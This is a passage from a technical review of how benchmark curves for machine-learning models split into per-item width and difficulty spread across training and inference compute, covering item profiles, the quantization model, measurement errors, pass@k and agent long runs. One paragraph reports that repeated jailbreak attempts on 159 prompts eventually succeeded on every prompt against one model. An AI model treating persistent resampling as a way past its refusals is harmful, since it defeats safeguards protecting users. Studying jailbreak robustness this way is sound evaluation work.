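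Kaplun and colleagues found images whose profiles stay close to the diagonal, which they call compatible, although they note that one might have expected every profile to be a step. They sorted the rest into easy images, which even poor classifiers label correctly; hard images, which even the best ones get wrong; and non-monotone images, on which success falls noticeably as average accuracy grows. An image is non-monotone if the falls in its profile add up to more than 0.1. Any other image goes into the group whose template is closest to its profile, where the template is a line at 1 for easy images, a line at 0 for hard ones and the diagonal for compatible ones.

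Many images are compatible in ImageNet's own test set and in a newer set collected the same way, but far fewer are compatible among sketches, artistic renditions and photographs chosen to fool classifiers. A large compatible group does not imply a low spread share, because the sorting has no template for a step. If a profile jumps when average accuracy is 50%, its squared distance to the diagonal is one-sixth of its squared distance to either flat line. Any image whose profile jumps at an average accuracy between 18% and 82% would count as compatible. The size of the compatible group therefore cannot show how many images improve gradually, although the individual profiles can.

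The width of the gradual profiles comes entirely from differences between training runs, because a trained classifier always gives the same image the same label. A success rate of 60% therefore means that 60% of the runs label the image correctly. On CIFAR-10, each run also used a different random sample of the training images. A single run could still learn each image abruptly, as single runs of the Pythia language models did with some test items.

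Training methods affected the profiles more than the type of classifier did. When the researchers pretrained classifiers on ImageNet and adapted them to CIFAR-10, the great majority of CIFAR-10 images became compatible, and almost all the non-monotone profiles disappeared. An item's width therefore depends on how the classifiers were trained as well as on the item itself.

Some of the drops in accuracy were real. The researchers used another model to screen out images with wrong or ambiguous labels, then picked 1,000 images on which one type of classifier got worse as it improved elsewhere. As accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 60% to 80%, accuracy on these images fell by about 20 points. A second type of classifier, which was not used to select the images, showed the same decline.

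### Sharp subtasks and gradual tokens

Language models' average loss on the next token falls smoothly as the models grow, roughly following a power law, even though much of what a model has to learn seems to be all or nothing. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* that knowledge comes in indivisible pieces, or "quanta", each of which a model has either learned or not. The smooth curve would then be an average over many small jumps.

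The proposal assumes that models learn the most useful pieces first and that usefulness follows a power law. If the piece in place k helps with a share of tokens proportional to k^(−(α+1)), where α is a positive constant, a model that has learned the first n pieces still lacks those from n + 1 onwards. Its avoidable loss is proportional to

Σ k^(−(α+1)) over all k > n ≈ n^(−α) / α.

If every piece takes up the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to model size, and the avoidable loss falls in proportion to size raised to the power −α. If a model instead needs a fixed number of examples of each piece in its training data, n grows in proportion to the amount of data raised to the power 1/(α+1). The loss then falls more slowly, with an exponent of −α/(α+1).

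Michaud and colleagues first tested the idea on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks. In each subtask, a small neural network had to classify the sum of three particular bits out of 100 as odd or even. The subtask frequencies followed a power law with α = 0.4, so the most common subtask appeared about 6,000 times as often as the rarest. The loss on each subtask stayed level and then dropped sharply, at different times for different subtasks, while the average loss over subtasks fell smoothly. The time needed to learn a subtask was roughly proportional to its frequency raised to the power −0.81, which spreads the thresholds over a factor of about 1,000 in training steps. A benchmark made of these subtasks would have a spread share close to 100%.

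Real text gave a different result. The researchers measured the loss on about 10 million tokens for seven Pythia models, with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters outside their embedding layers. The loss dropped at a single model size on some tokens, but it improved at several sizes on most. The researchers use terms from genetics for the two kinds of token. They call those with a single drop monogenic, because a single quantum would explain them, and those with several improvements polygenic.

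The item width of a polygenic token can consist of several jumps. Suppose that the loss on one token falls in four equal, vertical steps, each a decade of compute after the last. Its curve has a standard deviation of 1.12 decades, all of it item width. If the four steps happened on four different tokens, the same 1.12 decades would be difficulty spread. Learning in small, abrupt pieces can therefore produce any spread share, depending on how many pieces a typical question needs.

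The probability of success on a token can also rise faster than the loss falls. If the loss falls steadily from 8 bits to zero over four decades of compute, the middle 80% of the fall takes 3.2 decades. The probability of the right token is 2^(−loss), which rises from 10% to 90% in 1.6 decades. The loss curves of single tokens therefore tend to overstate how gradually a model becomes reliable on them.

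Michaud and colleagues warn that their sharpest curves may be noise, because they trained only one model of each size. With several random seeds per size, they could have checked whether the average loss on an apparently monogenic token falls smoothly. They also say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything models learn is discrete. Where improvement is gradual, a smooth process may be a simpler explanation than many hidden jumps.

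### Later work on the quantization model

*Olmo Hybrid* (2026) builds on this model to explain why language models with more expressive designs scale better. It assumes that each token depends on exactly one task, which a language model has either learned or not. This assumption makes the mathematics tractable but does not account for the finding that most tokens improve at several scales. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that researchers can identify quanta only after training, that these quanta often do not correspond to recognisable skills, and that the model usually treats skills as independent although some build on others.

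The largest test so far supports one part of the idea. In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tracked the loss on individual tokens in more than 110 training runs, varying the number of training steps, the amount of data and the model size (up to 6 billion parameters). They fitted an S-shaped drop to each token's loss, with a centre, a steepness and a height. The typical token's loss stayed high, dropped within a limited interval and then levelled off. The timing of the drop varied widely between tokens, but its shape was similar for those learned early and late.

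The researchers then replaced each token's drop with the average drop, keeping only the differences in timing. The result closely matched the rate at which the total loss fell on all three axes. They conclude that the shape of the total curve comes mainly from when tokens are learned. In terms of the split, this suggests a high spread share for the loss on ordinary text.

Wang and colleagues also partly answer the concern about seeds. The examples they show had similar curves in three independent runs, with the drop at about the same time in each. In the Pythia experiments on single test items, by contrast, the timing of the jump differed from seed to seed. Both findings may hold if models learn common patterns in text at more predictable times than the skills in the Pythia experiments.

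Their method cannot determine how many tokens are polygenic, because it fits only one drop per token. If the loss on a token falls in four steps, the fit shows a single, wider drop. The test of model size also covers only about a twelvefold range, from 0.42 to 5 billion operations per token, so if a token's loss falls gradually, much of its curve could lie outside that range.

Another difficulty is that Wang and colleagues write their curves in terms of training steps, data or model size rather than the logarithms of these quantities. A drop that takes 10,000 steps covers 0.22 decades if it is centred on step 20,000, but only 0.02 if it is centred on step 200,000. Drops that look alike on their axis can therefore differ tenfold in item width, and calculating a spread share on log compute would require refitting the tokens.

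## Checking for errors that distort the split

Sampling noise, gaps between models and faulty questions can all change an estimated spread share. Some of these errors shift variance between item width and difficulty spread without changing the aggregate curve, so a close fit to the average score cannot rule them out.

### Errors that exaggerate difficulty spread

Models answer each question a limited number of times, so every estimated threshold contains some error. These errors make the estimates more spread out than the true thresholds. If the errors are independent of the thresholds, the variance of the estimates equals the true variance plus the average variance of the errors.

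For logistic items, the size of this error is easy to derive. Suppose that models h decades apart cover an item's whole rise, and that each answers n times. The estimated mean position of the curve is a constant minus h times the sum of the success rates, because every extra success moves the curve to the left. Each success rate has a sampling variance of P(1 − P)/n. These add up to about s/(hn), where s is the scale of the logistic curve, and multiplying by h² gives an error variance of

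hs/n.

With models half a decade apart and an item width of one decade (s = 0.55), this comes to 0.28 for one answer per model and 0.014 for 20. The measured variance of the item curve is too small by the same amount on average, because it is calculated around the estimated mean instead of the true one. Noise therefore moves variance from item width to difficulty spread without changing the total. Extra answers reduce the noise less than this formula implies if they vary more than independent draws would, as Buran and Čadek found.

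If the spread share falls as the number of answers grows, noise is probably inflating it. One remedy is to split each model's answers into two halves and estimate every item's position from each half. The two sets of errors are independent, so the covariance between the two sets of positions estimates the true variance. If each model answered only once, the models themselves can be divided alternately between the two halves. Another remedy is to estimate the noise and remove it, as Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) do in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* with the Kiefer–Wolfowitz estimator, which finds the distribution of true success rates that makes the observed counts most probable.

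The problem is more severe when each model gives only one right-or-wrong answer per item. Any method that only locates the point where answers switch from wrong to right gives every item a width of zero and the benchmark a spread share of 100%. Fitting a curve to each item separately does not fully solve this. If an item's success rate rises in equal steps across eight models, as in the earlier example, single answers still switch cleanly from wrong to right 24% of the time, and the best-fitting logistic curve is then vertical.

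Repeated answers are the best remedy. Without them, a researcher can estimate one common steepness from all items together, because the number of items that break the expected order reflects how gradual the curves are. This does not work for answers from greedy decoding, in which a model always picks its most probable next token, because broken orders then reflect differences between models. Repeating the questions would also produce the same answers.

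Training only one model of each size also inflates the spread, because random variation between training runs then looks like variation in item difficulty. This random variation barely shows in the average score. *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?* (Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) compared versions of BERT, an early language model, that differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning (further training on one task). Two models of the same size disagreed on about 8% of items, though their accuracies differed by only 0.1 percentage points. A researcher who selects the sharpest jumps between single runs will therefore include many cases where the smaller model was unlucky or the larger one lucky.

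Training several seeds per size reveals the problem. *PolyPythias* (2025), which covers fifty pretraining runs, uses Cohen's κ to measure how well seeds agree on individual answers; κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. If there is only one run per size, averaging several neighbouring checkpoints removes some of the noise. *Signal and Noise* (2025) reports that such averaging improved predictions of large models' performance from small ones. However, averaging checkpoints cannot remove differences between seeds, because all the checkpoints come from the same run.

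### Errors that exaggerate item width

Wide compute gaps between models make jumps look gradual. Spreading an instant jump evenly over a gap of h decades gives the item a variance of h²/12. For a one-decade gap, that is a width of 0.29 decades. For items that rise over a range much wider than the gap, the added variance is h²/6.

With abrupt items, a coarse grid also adds h²/12 to the variance of the positions, because each threshold moves to the middle of its gap. If the true difficulty spread is one decade and the models are one decade apart, the spread share comes out at 93% instead of 100%. To check for this error, a researcher can drop every second model and repeat the calculation. If the item widths grow markedly, the full grid is probably too coarse as well, which can be fixed by adding models between the existing ones but not by collecting more answers from the same models.

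Item difficulty may also differ between model families. Suppose that within each family, items have a width of 0.3 decades and their thresholds have a variance of 1.36, of which 1.0 is common to all families and 0.36 comes from family-specific shifts. Each family on its own has a spread share of 94%. Fitting one curve per item to all families together counts these shifts as item width and lowers the share to 69%. In an IRT fit, the same error appears as low discrimination.

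*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) explains that IRT assumes a model's success on one item does not help to predict its success on another once its ability is known. This assumption fails if both items depend on a factor other than ability, even if the model keeps no memory between questions. The error therefore shows up as clusters in the residuals, such as a model family that beats its predicted success rate on a whole group of items.

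Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue (2026), in *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients*, suggest that a single ability may be enough for language models, because they all learn by predicting internet text. Some results in *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* suggest otherwise. The share of GSM8K questions with suspicious falls rises from under 4% within the Qwen2.5 family to 28.13% for the mixed set of models. The models in both sets are ordered by accuracy, so differences in overall ability cannot explain the increase.

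The remedy is to fit each family separately and average the resulting shares, or to add a second ability to the model. Researchers can also fit groups of items separately. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) fits its models independently to 53 tables of results, one for each language or combination of language and subject area.

Model families can also differ on all items at once, because some developers get more ability out of the same compute. A model that performs as if it had three times its actual compute is plotted about half a decade too far left on the compute axis. Such misplacements widen every item curve but don't change the average thresholds. If the difficulty spread is 1 decade, the item width is 0.5 decades and the standard deviation of the misplacements is 0.5 decades, the spread share drops from 80% to 67%.

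This error shows up as a model that lies above or below the fitted curves on nearly all items. To correct it, a researcher can estimate a horizontal shift for each family, or place each model at the amount of compute a reference family needs to reach the same ability. The result then describes the reference family's compute.

### Errors that can go either way

Some items lie outside the range of the models. Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, tested 31 models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters on 1,485 problems from five benchmarks. Of these problems, 17.3% were solved by every model and 9.8% by none. Dropping such items makes the difficulty spread look too small. For example, if thresholds are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one decade and the models cover only the central two decades, the remaining thresholds have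 a standard deviation of 0.54 decades. With an item width of 0.3 decades, the share due to difficulty spread falls from 92% to 76%.

Selecting items for predictability can have the same effect. *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs* (2025) forecasts scores from a predictable subset of questions. That subset excludes many difficult MATH questions, on which a 12-billion-parameter model scored near zero.

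The range can also cut off part of an item's rise. If a researcher treats the visible part as the whole rise, the item looks too narrow and the share comes out too high. It is better to keep these items and use only what can be inferred from the data, for instance that an item's threshold probably lies above the strongest model. The share then depends on how far above, so it is best to report the share for several plausible distances.

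Guessing causes similar errors. Suppose success on a four-option question jumps from 25% to 100%, and the weakest model tested is three decades of compute below the jump. A researcher who ignores the 25% guessing floor will count it as a rise at the weakest model, so the item seems to have a width of 1.3 decades instead of zero. Setting the floor too high hides real early successes and makes the curve look too steep. Ignoring the floor can also add difficulty spread to a benchmark that mixes question types, because a 50% success rate is halfway from the floor to 100% on a free-form question but only a third of the way on a four-option question.

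The three-parameter IRT model estimates a floor for each item, but it needs results from models weak enough to score near it. Shuffling the options between attempts is more reliable, because a model that always picks the first option then succeeds a quarter of the time on every four-option item.

Faulty questions are harder to recognise. Hardy and colleagues distinguish wrong answer keys, wrong grading, ambiguous wording and questions that test something other than the intended skill. An item with a wrong key may look unsolvable, and if the researcher gives it a very high threshold, it adds to the spread. If stronger models do worse on the item, it can instead inflate the item-width term, as in the IRT fits described earlier.

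To find such items, Hardy and colleagues compare each item with every other item. For each pair, they fit the never-decreasing function that best predicts results on one item from results on the other, and calculate the share of variance it explains. They make this number negative if success on one item tends to go with failure on the other, then average each item's numbers over all its pairs. Sound items should have clearly positive averages, so a human reviewer checks the items with the lowest averages first. On three AI benchmarks and two tests taken by people, this method was consistently among the best at ranking known bad items above good ones for review.

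However, deleting every low-ranked item would raise the spread share, because it would also remove sound items whose very gradual curves make them weakly related to the others. Reviewers should correct or remove only the items in which they find a fault, and researchers should report the spread share before and after these changes.

Items that get worse with scale can make the calculation give impossible results. Suppose that success on an item falls from 30% to 20% one decade below some reference point and rises to 100% one decade above it. If the fall counts as a negative rise, the variance equation gives the item a mean position 1.29 decades above the reference point, beyond where the rise happened, and gives the curve a variance of −0.65. Fitting a curve that never falls avoids these results but hides the dip, so it is worth knowing how many real falls there are.

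### How often larger models do worse

Zhong and colleagues answered this question for BERT. They pretrained five model sizes with 10 seeds each and fine-tuned every model five times on each of three tasks, which gave 50 models per size and task. Most of their published results concern MNLI, in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. A comparison of one model of each size suggested that BERT-LARGE was worse than BERT-BASE, the next smaller size, on 4.5% of items and better on 7%, a net gain of 2.5 points. But two copies of BERT-BASE with different fine-tuning seeds differed on more than 2.5% of items.

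To measure how much was luck, the researchers compared two groups that each contained half of the small models and half of the large ones, so that any difference between the groups came from chance rather than size. For both the real comparison and this mixed one, they counted the items on which accuracy fell by more than a cut-off. They proved that, with independent seeds, the difference between the two counts is on average no larger than the true share of items that get worse.

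Between the smallest model, BERT-MINI, and BERT-LARGE, accuracy fell by at least 40 percentage points on 4.22% of the items. In the mixed groups, it fell that much on 0.35%. BERT-LARGE was therefore worse than BERT-MINI on at least about 4% of items, although its overall accuracy was 10 points higher. It was worse than BERT-BASE on at least 1.2%. Wrong labels explain only part of this. Among MNLI items that BERT-MINI almost always got right and BERT-LARGE almost always got wrong, Zhong and colleagues judged 66% of the labels correct, compared with 86% in a control group.

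Hakim (2026) examined the same question in much larger models. On 7.7% of the problems, models with up to 10 billion parameters did better on average than models with 70 billion or more, by a mean of 28.4 percentage points. The study guards less well against chance than the BERT work, because each model gave one greedy answer and there was no comparison between seeds. Hakim cites the positive gap on all 115 of these problems as a sign that the effect is systematic, but the problems were selected for having a positive gap.

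When Hakim told seven of the models to answer briefly, the large ones improved on these problems from 40.2% to 66.5%, and the gap shrank from 44.2 to 14.8 points. On GSM8K and the MMLU science questions, the large models overtook the small ones. Some improvement was expected, because the large models had already failed these problems and any new prompt gives them another chance. By the same logic, the small models' scores should have fallen enough to remove much of their lead, but they fell by only 3.1 points. Long answers therefore probably caused some of the large models' failures, so an item curve can fall under one prompt and rise under another.

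Chakma and colleagues measured the noise in item-level comparisons more carefully. They trained a small Qwen2.5 model with reinforcement learning under five seeds and listed the mathematics problems that each trained model solved at most 10% of the time. With 32 answers per problem, the lists from two seeds shared 75% of the problems that appeared on either. Two lists made from separate sets of answers by the same model shared only 80%. Resampling one model therefore reproduced about 81% of the apparent disagreement between seeds.

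Chakma and colleagues calculated how many answers per problem a reproducible list requires. Two lists from the same model share 63% of their problems with 8 answers per problem and 80% with about 40, and reaching 90% would take a projected 242. These numbers depend on how many problems lie near the cut-off. Pooling all the answers into one success rate worked better than splitting them. With 128 answers per problem, pooled lists shared 88% of their problems, compared with 79% for lists that required a problem to count as hard in each of four blocks of 32.

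Many declines also reverse as models grow further. Eleven tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest for tasks on which larger models do worse, seemed to show steadily declining performance. *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped* (2023) tested models trained with five times more compute and found that performance still declined on only four of the tasks, while on six it fell and then recovered. The paper attributes the dips to a distracting easier task that only sufficiently large models can ignore. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) studied models that process images and text, and found curves that both rose and fell in 87% of the affected combinations of model family and subtask. But some of its subtasks have only about 20 questions, so a net change of five answers moves accuracy by 25 percentage points.

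### Opposite trends on easy and hard questions

Averaging over questions of different difficulty usually makes a curve smoother. But Wu and Lo found opposite trends on easy and hard MMLU questions, and averaging opposite trends can hide change and then produce a jump.

Suppose that as compute grows, the score on easy questions goes from 50% to 60%, back to 50% and then up to 80%. The score on hard questions goes from 30% to 20%, back to 30% and then up to 60%. If half the questions are easy, the average stays at 40% through the first two changes, then jumps to 70% when both scores rise together. The jump could not have been predicted from the earlier averages. Wu and Lo therefore fit separate curves to easy and hard questions and use both to forecast the score beyond the jump.

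The effect appeared in a continuous score for the right answer. In plain accuracy, the hardest groups stayed near zero, so a split based on accuracy would not show their dip. Wu and Lo also found no such pattern on ARC and HellaSwag. To check how much of the pattern comes from the way they sorted the questions, a researcher could sort them using half of the models and plot the results of the other half.

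A later paper, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, presents the idea as a challenge to the view that scale alone explains sudden abilities. Another, *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs*, groups questions by how their scores change with scale, a method that does not require scores on easy and hard questions to move in opposite directions. It found that scores on some questions in BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, oscillate and improve little with more compute.

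Zhao and colleagues found another way for a U-shaped curve to arise. On a counting task, average accuracy over many seeds first fell and then rose as their small models got wider, but among the runs that reached at least 50% accuracy, wider models did better throughout. The average dipped because the probability of a successful run changed. A U-shaped item curve from one run per size could therefore be due to chance, even if the same shape appears in several groups of questions.

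The experimental setup can also affect the trend. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) re-examined an earlier study and found predictable scaling in only 39% of cases. Performance on a task that scaled predictably in one experiment could rise and fall in another, or show no trend. Before attributing a flat stretch to opposite trends in the easy and hard groups, a researcher should therefore plot each group separately, with several seeds, and check that the pattern holds with a different prompt.

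### A simulation with a known answer

The best test of the whole procedure is to run it on artificial data with a known spread share. For a share of 50%, a researcher can draw 1,000 thresholds from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one decade and give every item a logistic curve with a scale of 0.551, which makes its width one decade. The researcher then simulates 21 models, spaced half a decade apart from five decades below the average threshold to five above, drawing 1 answer per model and item in one version of the data and 20 in the other.

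The formulas above give the results to expect if floors and ceilings are fixed at 0% and 100% and each rise is spread evenly over its gap:

| | True value | 1 answer per model | 20 answers per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of the items' mean positions | 1.00 | 1.28 | 1.01 |
| Average variance of the item curves | 1.00 | 0.77 | 1.03 |
| Spread share | 50% | 62% | 50% |

These values apply before the program averages neighbouring models to remove falls in the success rate. Averaging preserves the sum of the success rates, so it leaves the mean positions unchanged, but it makes the item curves narrower. With one answer per model, the final share will therefore be above 62%. The random draw of 1,000 thresholds alone moves the share by about one percentage point between simulations, so a few repetitions are enough to see the difference.

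The researcher should compare both variances as well as the share, since two errors can cancel in the ratio. The variances should also add up to the variance of the aggregate curve before the averaging step. If the researcher splits the 20 answers into halves, the covariance between the two sets of positions should be close to 1.00. If a program fails these tests on clean data, its share on real data will not be trustworthy.

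The simulations in *Item Response Scaling Laws* are a convenient template for checking an IRT fit. They draw abilities and difficulties from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, which implies a spread share of 23% when all discriminations equal 1. Raising the standard deviation of the difficulties to 1.81 increases the share to 50%. In the two-parameter version, where the logarithm of the discriminations has a standard deviation of 0.5, a 50% share requires difficulties with a standard deviation of 2.33.

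The next step is to make the simulation resemble the real study by using the actual models' compute, then adding guessing, differences between seeds and shifts between families one at a time. This shows how far each error alone moves the result. Repeating the simulation with true shares of 20% and 80% also helps. If the procedure returns nearly the same estimate for both, the real data cannot determine the split, however precise the estimate looks.

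## Testing the split on inference compute

Simulated data have a known spread share but don't come from real models. Inference compute, which a trained model uses while answering, allows a test with real models and much less guesswork. To increase training compute tenfold, a developer has to train another model, which may differ from the last in its seed, data and recipe. An evaluator can increase inference compute tenfold with the same model by letting it make ten times as many attempts or work ten times as long on one.

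Each inference run also gives more information than a trained model, which provides a success rate at only one amount of training compute. A run that succeeds after 3 million tokens would have failed at every smaller budget and succeeded at every larger one. Because a solved task stays solved, the curve of cumulative success never falls, as the variance split requires.

### Repeated attempts at one question

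Suppose a model solves a question with probability p on each independent attempt. The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, known as pass@k, is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k ≈ 1 − exp(−pk),

where the approximation holds for small p. Only the product pk matters, so on a logarithmic axis of attempts, a smaller p moves the curve to the right without changing its shape. The curve reaches 10% at pk = 0.105 and 90% at pk = 2.303, which is 1.34 decades later. Its standard deviation is π/√6 in natural-log units, or 0.557 decades. The item width is therefore known before anyone collects data.

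Any extra width in the average curve must come from differences in p between questions. Suppose log₁₀ p has a standard deviation of 1 across a benchmark's questions. The total variance is then 1 + 0.31 = 1.31, so the average curve has a standard deviation of 1.14 decades, and differences in p account for 76% of the variance.

The average score alone can determine the split only if the item width is known, as it is on this axis. If the average curve has a standard deviation of 1.5 decades, the spread share is 1 − 0.31/2.25, or 86%. The calculation works only when success rates are small, because a question with p = 0.5 is already halfway up its curve at the first attempt.

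In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) let models make up to 10,000 attempts per question. Pythia-160M solved 0.27% of 128 MATH problems with one attempt and 57% with 10,000. If every problem had a success rate of 0.27%, 1,000 attempts would have solved 93% of them and 10,000 practically all. Llama-3-8B-Instruct went from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.44% with 10,000, also on MATH. The chance of solving a single question rises by the same amount with 2.4 times as many attempts, but the benchmark needed 100 times as many. Both results imply that success rates differ widely between questions.

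Pass@k counts a question as solved if any attempt is right, so it describes practical performance only where something can identify the right answer, such as a proof checker or software tests. When a majority vote or a second model that scores answers selected one answer from Llama-3-8B-Instruct's attempts, the largest gain between 100 and 10,000 attempts was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

Voting also changes the item curves. As votes accumulate, success on a question approaches 100% if the model's most common answer is right and 0% if it is wrong, so some curves fall. The benchmark average can still be calculated from the individual questions. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) estimated how often models gave each answer to each question and used this to predict voting accuracy. Over 650 combinations of model, task and team size, the predictions were off by an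 average of 0.48 percentage points. Wang, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *On the Overscaling Curse of Parallel Thinking*, found that many questions reach their best accuracy with far fewer attempts than the number that maximises the benchmark's average.

### From exponential curves to a power law

On a single question, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts, k. If each attempt has a 50% chance of success, the chance that all ten fail is about 0.1%. Benchmark averages often improve much more slowly. Brown and colleagues could describe many of their averages with a power law in k, but it fitted some curves poorly, such as Llama-3-8B-Instruct's on a set of formal mathematics problems.

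Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, attribute the difference to the number of very hard questions. If p, the chance of solving a question in one attempt, is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average failure rate after k attempts is 1/(k + 1), which is 9% after ten attempts and 1% after a hundred. By then, nearly all the failures come from questions with a very small p.

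More generally, suppose that the density of success rates near zero is C·p^(b−1), with C and b positive constants. For large k, the average failure rate is then

∫ C p^(b−1) e^(−pk) dp ≈ C Γ(b) k^(−b),

where the gamma function Γ(b) is a constant for any given b. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse: under mild conditions, a power law in k requires this density near zero. With b = 0.3, for example, each tenfold reduction in p halves the number of questions per decade, and each tenfold increase in attempts halves the failure rate.

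They tested the explanation on the Pythia results for 128 MATH problems and on 159 prompts used to jailbreak leading models, or get them to comply with harmful requests. With repeated attempts, failure fell exponentially on every problem and prompt, while most averages followed a power law. Llama 3 8B Instruct's average failure rate under jailbreaking instead fell faster than any power law, because every prompt had eventually worked on this model and so it had no tail of very low success rates.

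The exponent also gives a spread share, if one assumes that the power law for p holds from the easiest question downwards and that even the easiest question has a small p. The natural logarithm of p then has a variance of 1/b², and the item variance in the same units is π²/6, so

spread share = 1 / (1 + 1.645b²).

This is 87% for b = 0.3 and 38% for b = 1. Assuming small success rates is realistic for much of these data, where the highest single-attempt rate was often only 1% or 10%.

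Success rates on the hardest questions are difficult to measure, because if a rate is far below 1/n, all n attempts will probably fail. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore fit a distribution of success rates to all the questions, and it only has to predict how many of them will show no successes. In tests on synthetic data, this method recovered the exponent with about a tenth of the relative error of a line fitted to the average curve. But a question with a wrong answer key can look like a very hard one. Brown and colleagues traced Llama-3-70B-Instruct's failure to reach 100% on GSM8K to one such question.

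### One long run

An agent that works on a task for millions of tokens can build on what it has already done, so its success curve may differ in width from the curve for repeated independent attempts. In March 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular published results from long runs on hacking tasks. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same amount. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

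The straight line is an average, so it does not show the split by itself. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* (Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues) therefore examined individual tasks in two agent evaluations. The full evaluation used 107 tasks, with five runs per task and a budget of 50 million tokens per run.

The researchers found that when a model works on a task in one long run, the logarithm of the number of tokens it needs to succeed varies little from run to run. Under repeated sampling it varies more, with a standard deviation of 0.557 decades however hard the question is. They approximate each task's success curve with an S-shaped function based on a model in which progress is a random walk.

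Narrow task curves and a long, steady rise in the average imply a high spread share. If the average rises in a straight line from 0% to 100% over four decades of tokens, the variance is 1.33. With an illustrative item width of 0.3 decades, the spread share is then 93%. If the agent were only making independent short attempts, the share would be 77%.

Five runs per task are enough for this purpose if the tasks differ as much as in the example. The average position of five successful runs has a sampling variance one-fifth of the item variance, or 0.018 for a width of 0.3 decades. Runs that reach the budget without succeeding are a bigger problem, because leaving them out can make the task curve look too narrow.

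*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) reports that token use on coding tasks varies widely, both between problems and between runs on the same problem. This does not directly contradict the narrow curves, because the number of tokens used in a whole run, successful or not, is different from the number needed for success. But the variation makes it risky to assume that the curves are also narrow for other agents and tasks.

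### Longer tasks need more tokens

Tasks vary in difficulty, and one obvious reason is that they vary in length. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares the time a skilled human needs for a task with the fewest tokens any agent used to solve it, across 211 software tasks and 78 hacking tasks. The token count follows a power law in human time with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes a human ten times as long requires about 5 to 10 times as many tokens. AISI suggests that benchmark curves rise smoothly because each increase in the token budget lets agents solve another group of tasks.

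If task lengths on a benchmark have a standard deviation of one decade, this relation alone produces a difficulty spread of 0.7 to 1.0 decades of tokens. With task curves 0.3 decades wide, the spread share would be 84% to 92%. The exponent may be somewhat too high, though. Agents solve easy tasks more often, and the lowest token count among many successful runs tends to be lower than the lowest among a few. This lowers the estimates for short tasks more than those for long ones.

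Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons AI models' token use can grow over time. Models may take on larger tasks, or they may use more tokens on the same task. Only the second moves a model along a single item curve.

### Splitting the budget between runs

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) directly compares long runs with repeated ones. The AISI-led team tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. Each model made ten runs per task, five of them with feedback on whether its answers were right. It could submit many answers in one run, and when its context grew too long, summaries replaced the older parts.

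The team then calculated what would happen if the same total budget went to ten shorter runs instead of one long run. The table shows the average results at each benchmark's largest budget, which ranged from 5 million to 30 million tokens.

| Benchmark | One long run succeeds | At least one of ten short runs succeeds | Total budget above which ten runs do better |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medicine) | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 tokens |
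| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 tokens |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million tokens |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million tokens |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million tokens |

Giving each run a tenth of the tokens moves it a factor of ten to the left on its curve of success against tokens. If an agent always needs about 5 million tokens for a task, one run of 10 million solves it and ten runs of 1 million all fail. If half of all runs succeed early and the rest never do, ten runs solve the task 99.9% of the time. The late crossovers on the last three benchmarks suggest that many of their tasks require a minimum amount of work within a single run.

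The advantage of splitting the budget shrank with newer models on all five benchmarks. On FrontierMath, three of the newer models did worse with ten short runs than with one long run.

But long runs eventually lose this advantage. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) measures an agent's progress in Elo points, a rating scale on which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. With ten times as many independent answers, the best of the larger group beats the best of the smaller group with odds of ten to one, so independent sampling gains exactly 400 points for each tenfold increase in tokens. In pooled results from four benchmarks, all four agent systems fell below this rate by the largest budgets.

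A test's rules can also cause a plateau. McFadyen and colleagues stopped a run when the model had submitted three equivalent answers in a row. Even with feedback, this rule ended 86% of the failed runs on FrontierMath and 99% of those on SWE-Bench Pro. Most of these runs ended before reaching the token limit, so the failed tasks do not necessarily have thresholds just beyond it.

Cumulative scoring can also hide declines. On HealthBench, models often found a good answer and later replaced it with a worse one, but the main analysis used the best answer's score. Counting only the first or last submission lowered scores on most benchmarks.

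### Gains between model generations

The same study divided the gains of newer models into three parts. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two of five runs. Reliability is the share of runs on those tasks that succeed, and efficiency is the number of output tokens a successful run uses. The study measured all three on the five benchmarks above and a set of 71 hacking tasks.

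Reach increased significantly on all six benchmarks, and reliability on all except HealthBench. Newer models used significantly fewer tokens on only four of the six. The efficiency results for those four were similar when the comparison included only tasks that every model could solve.

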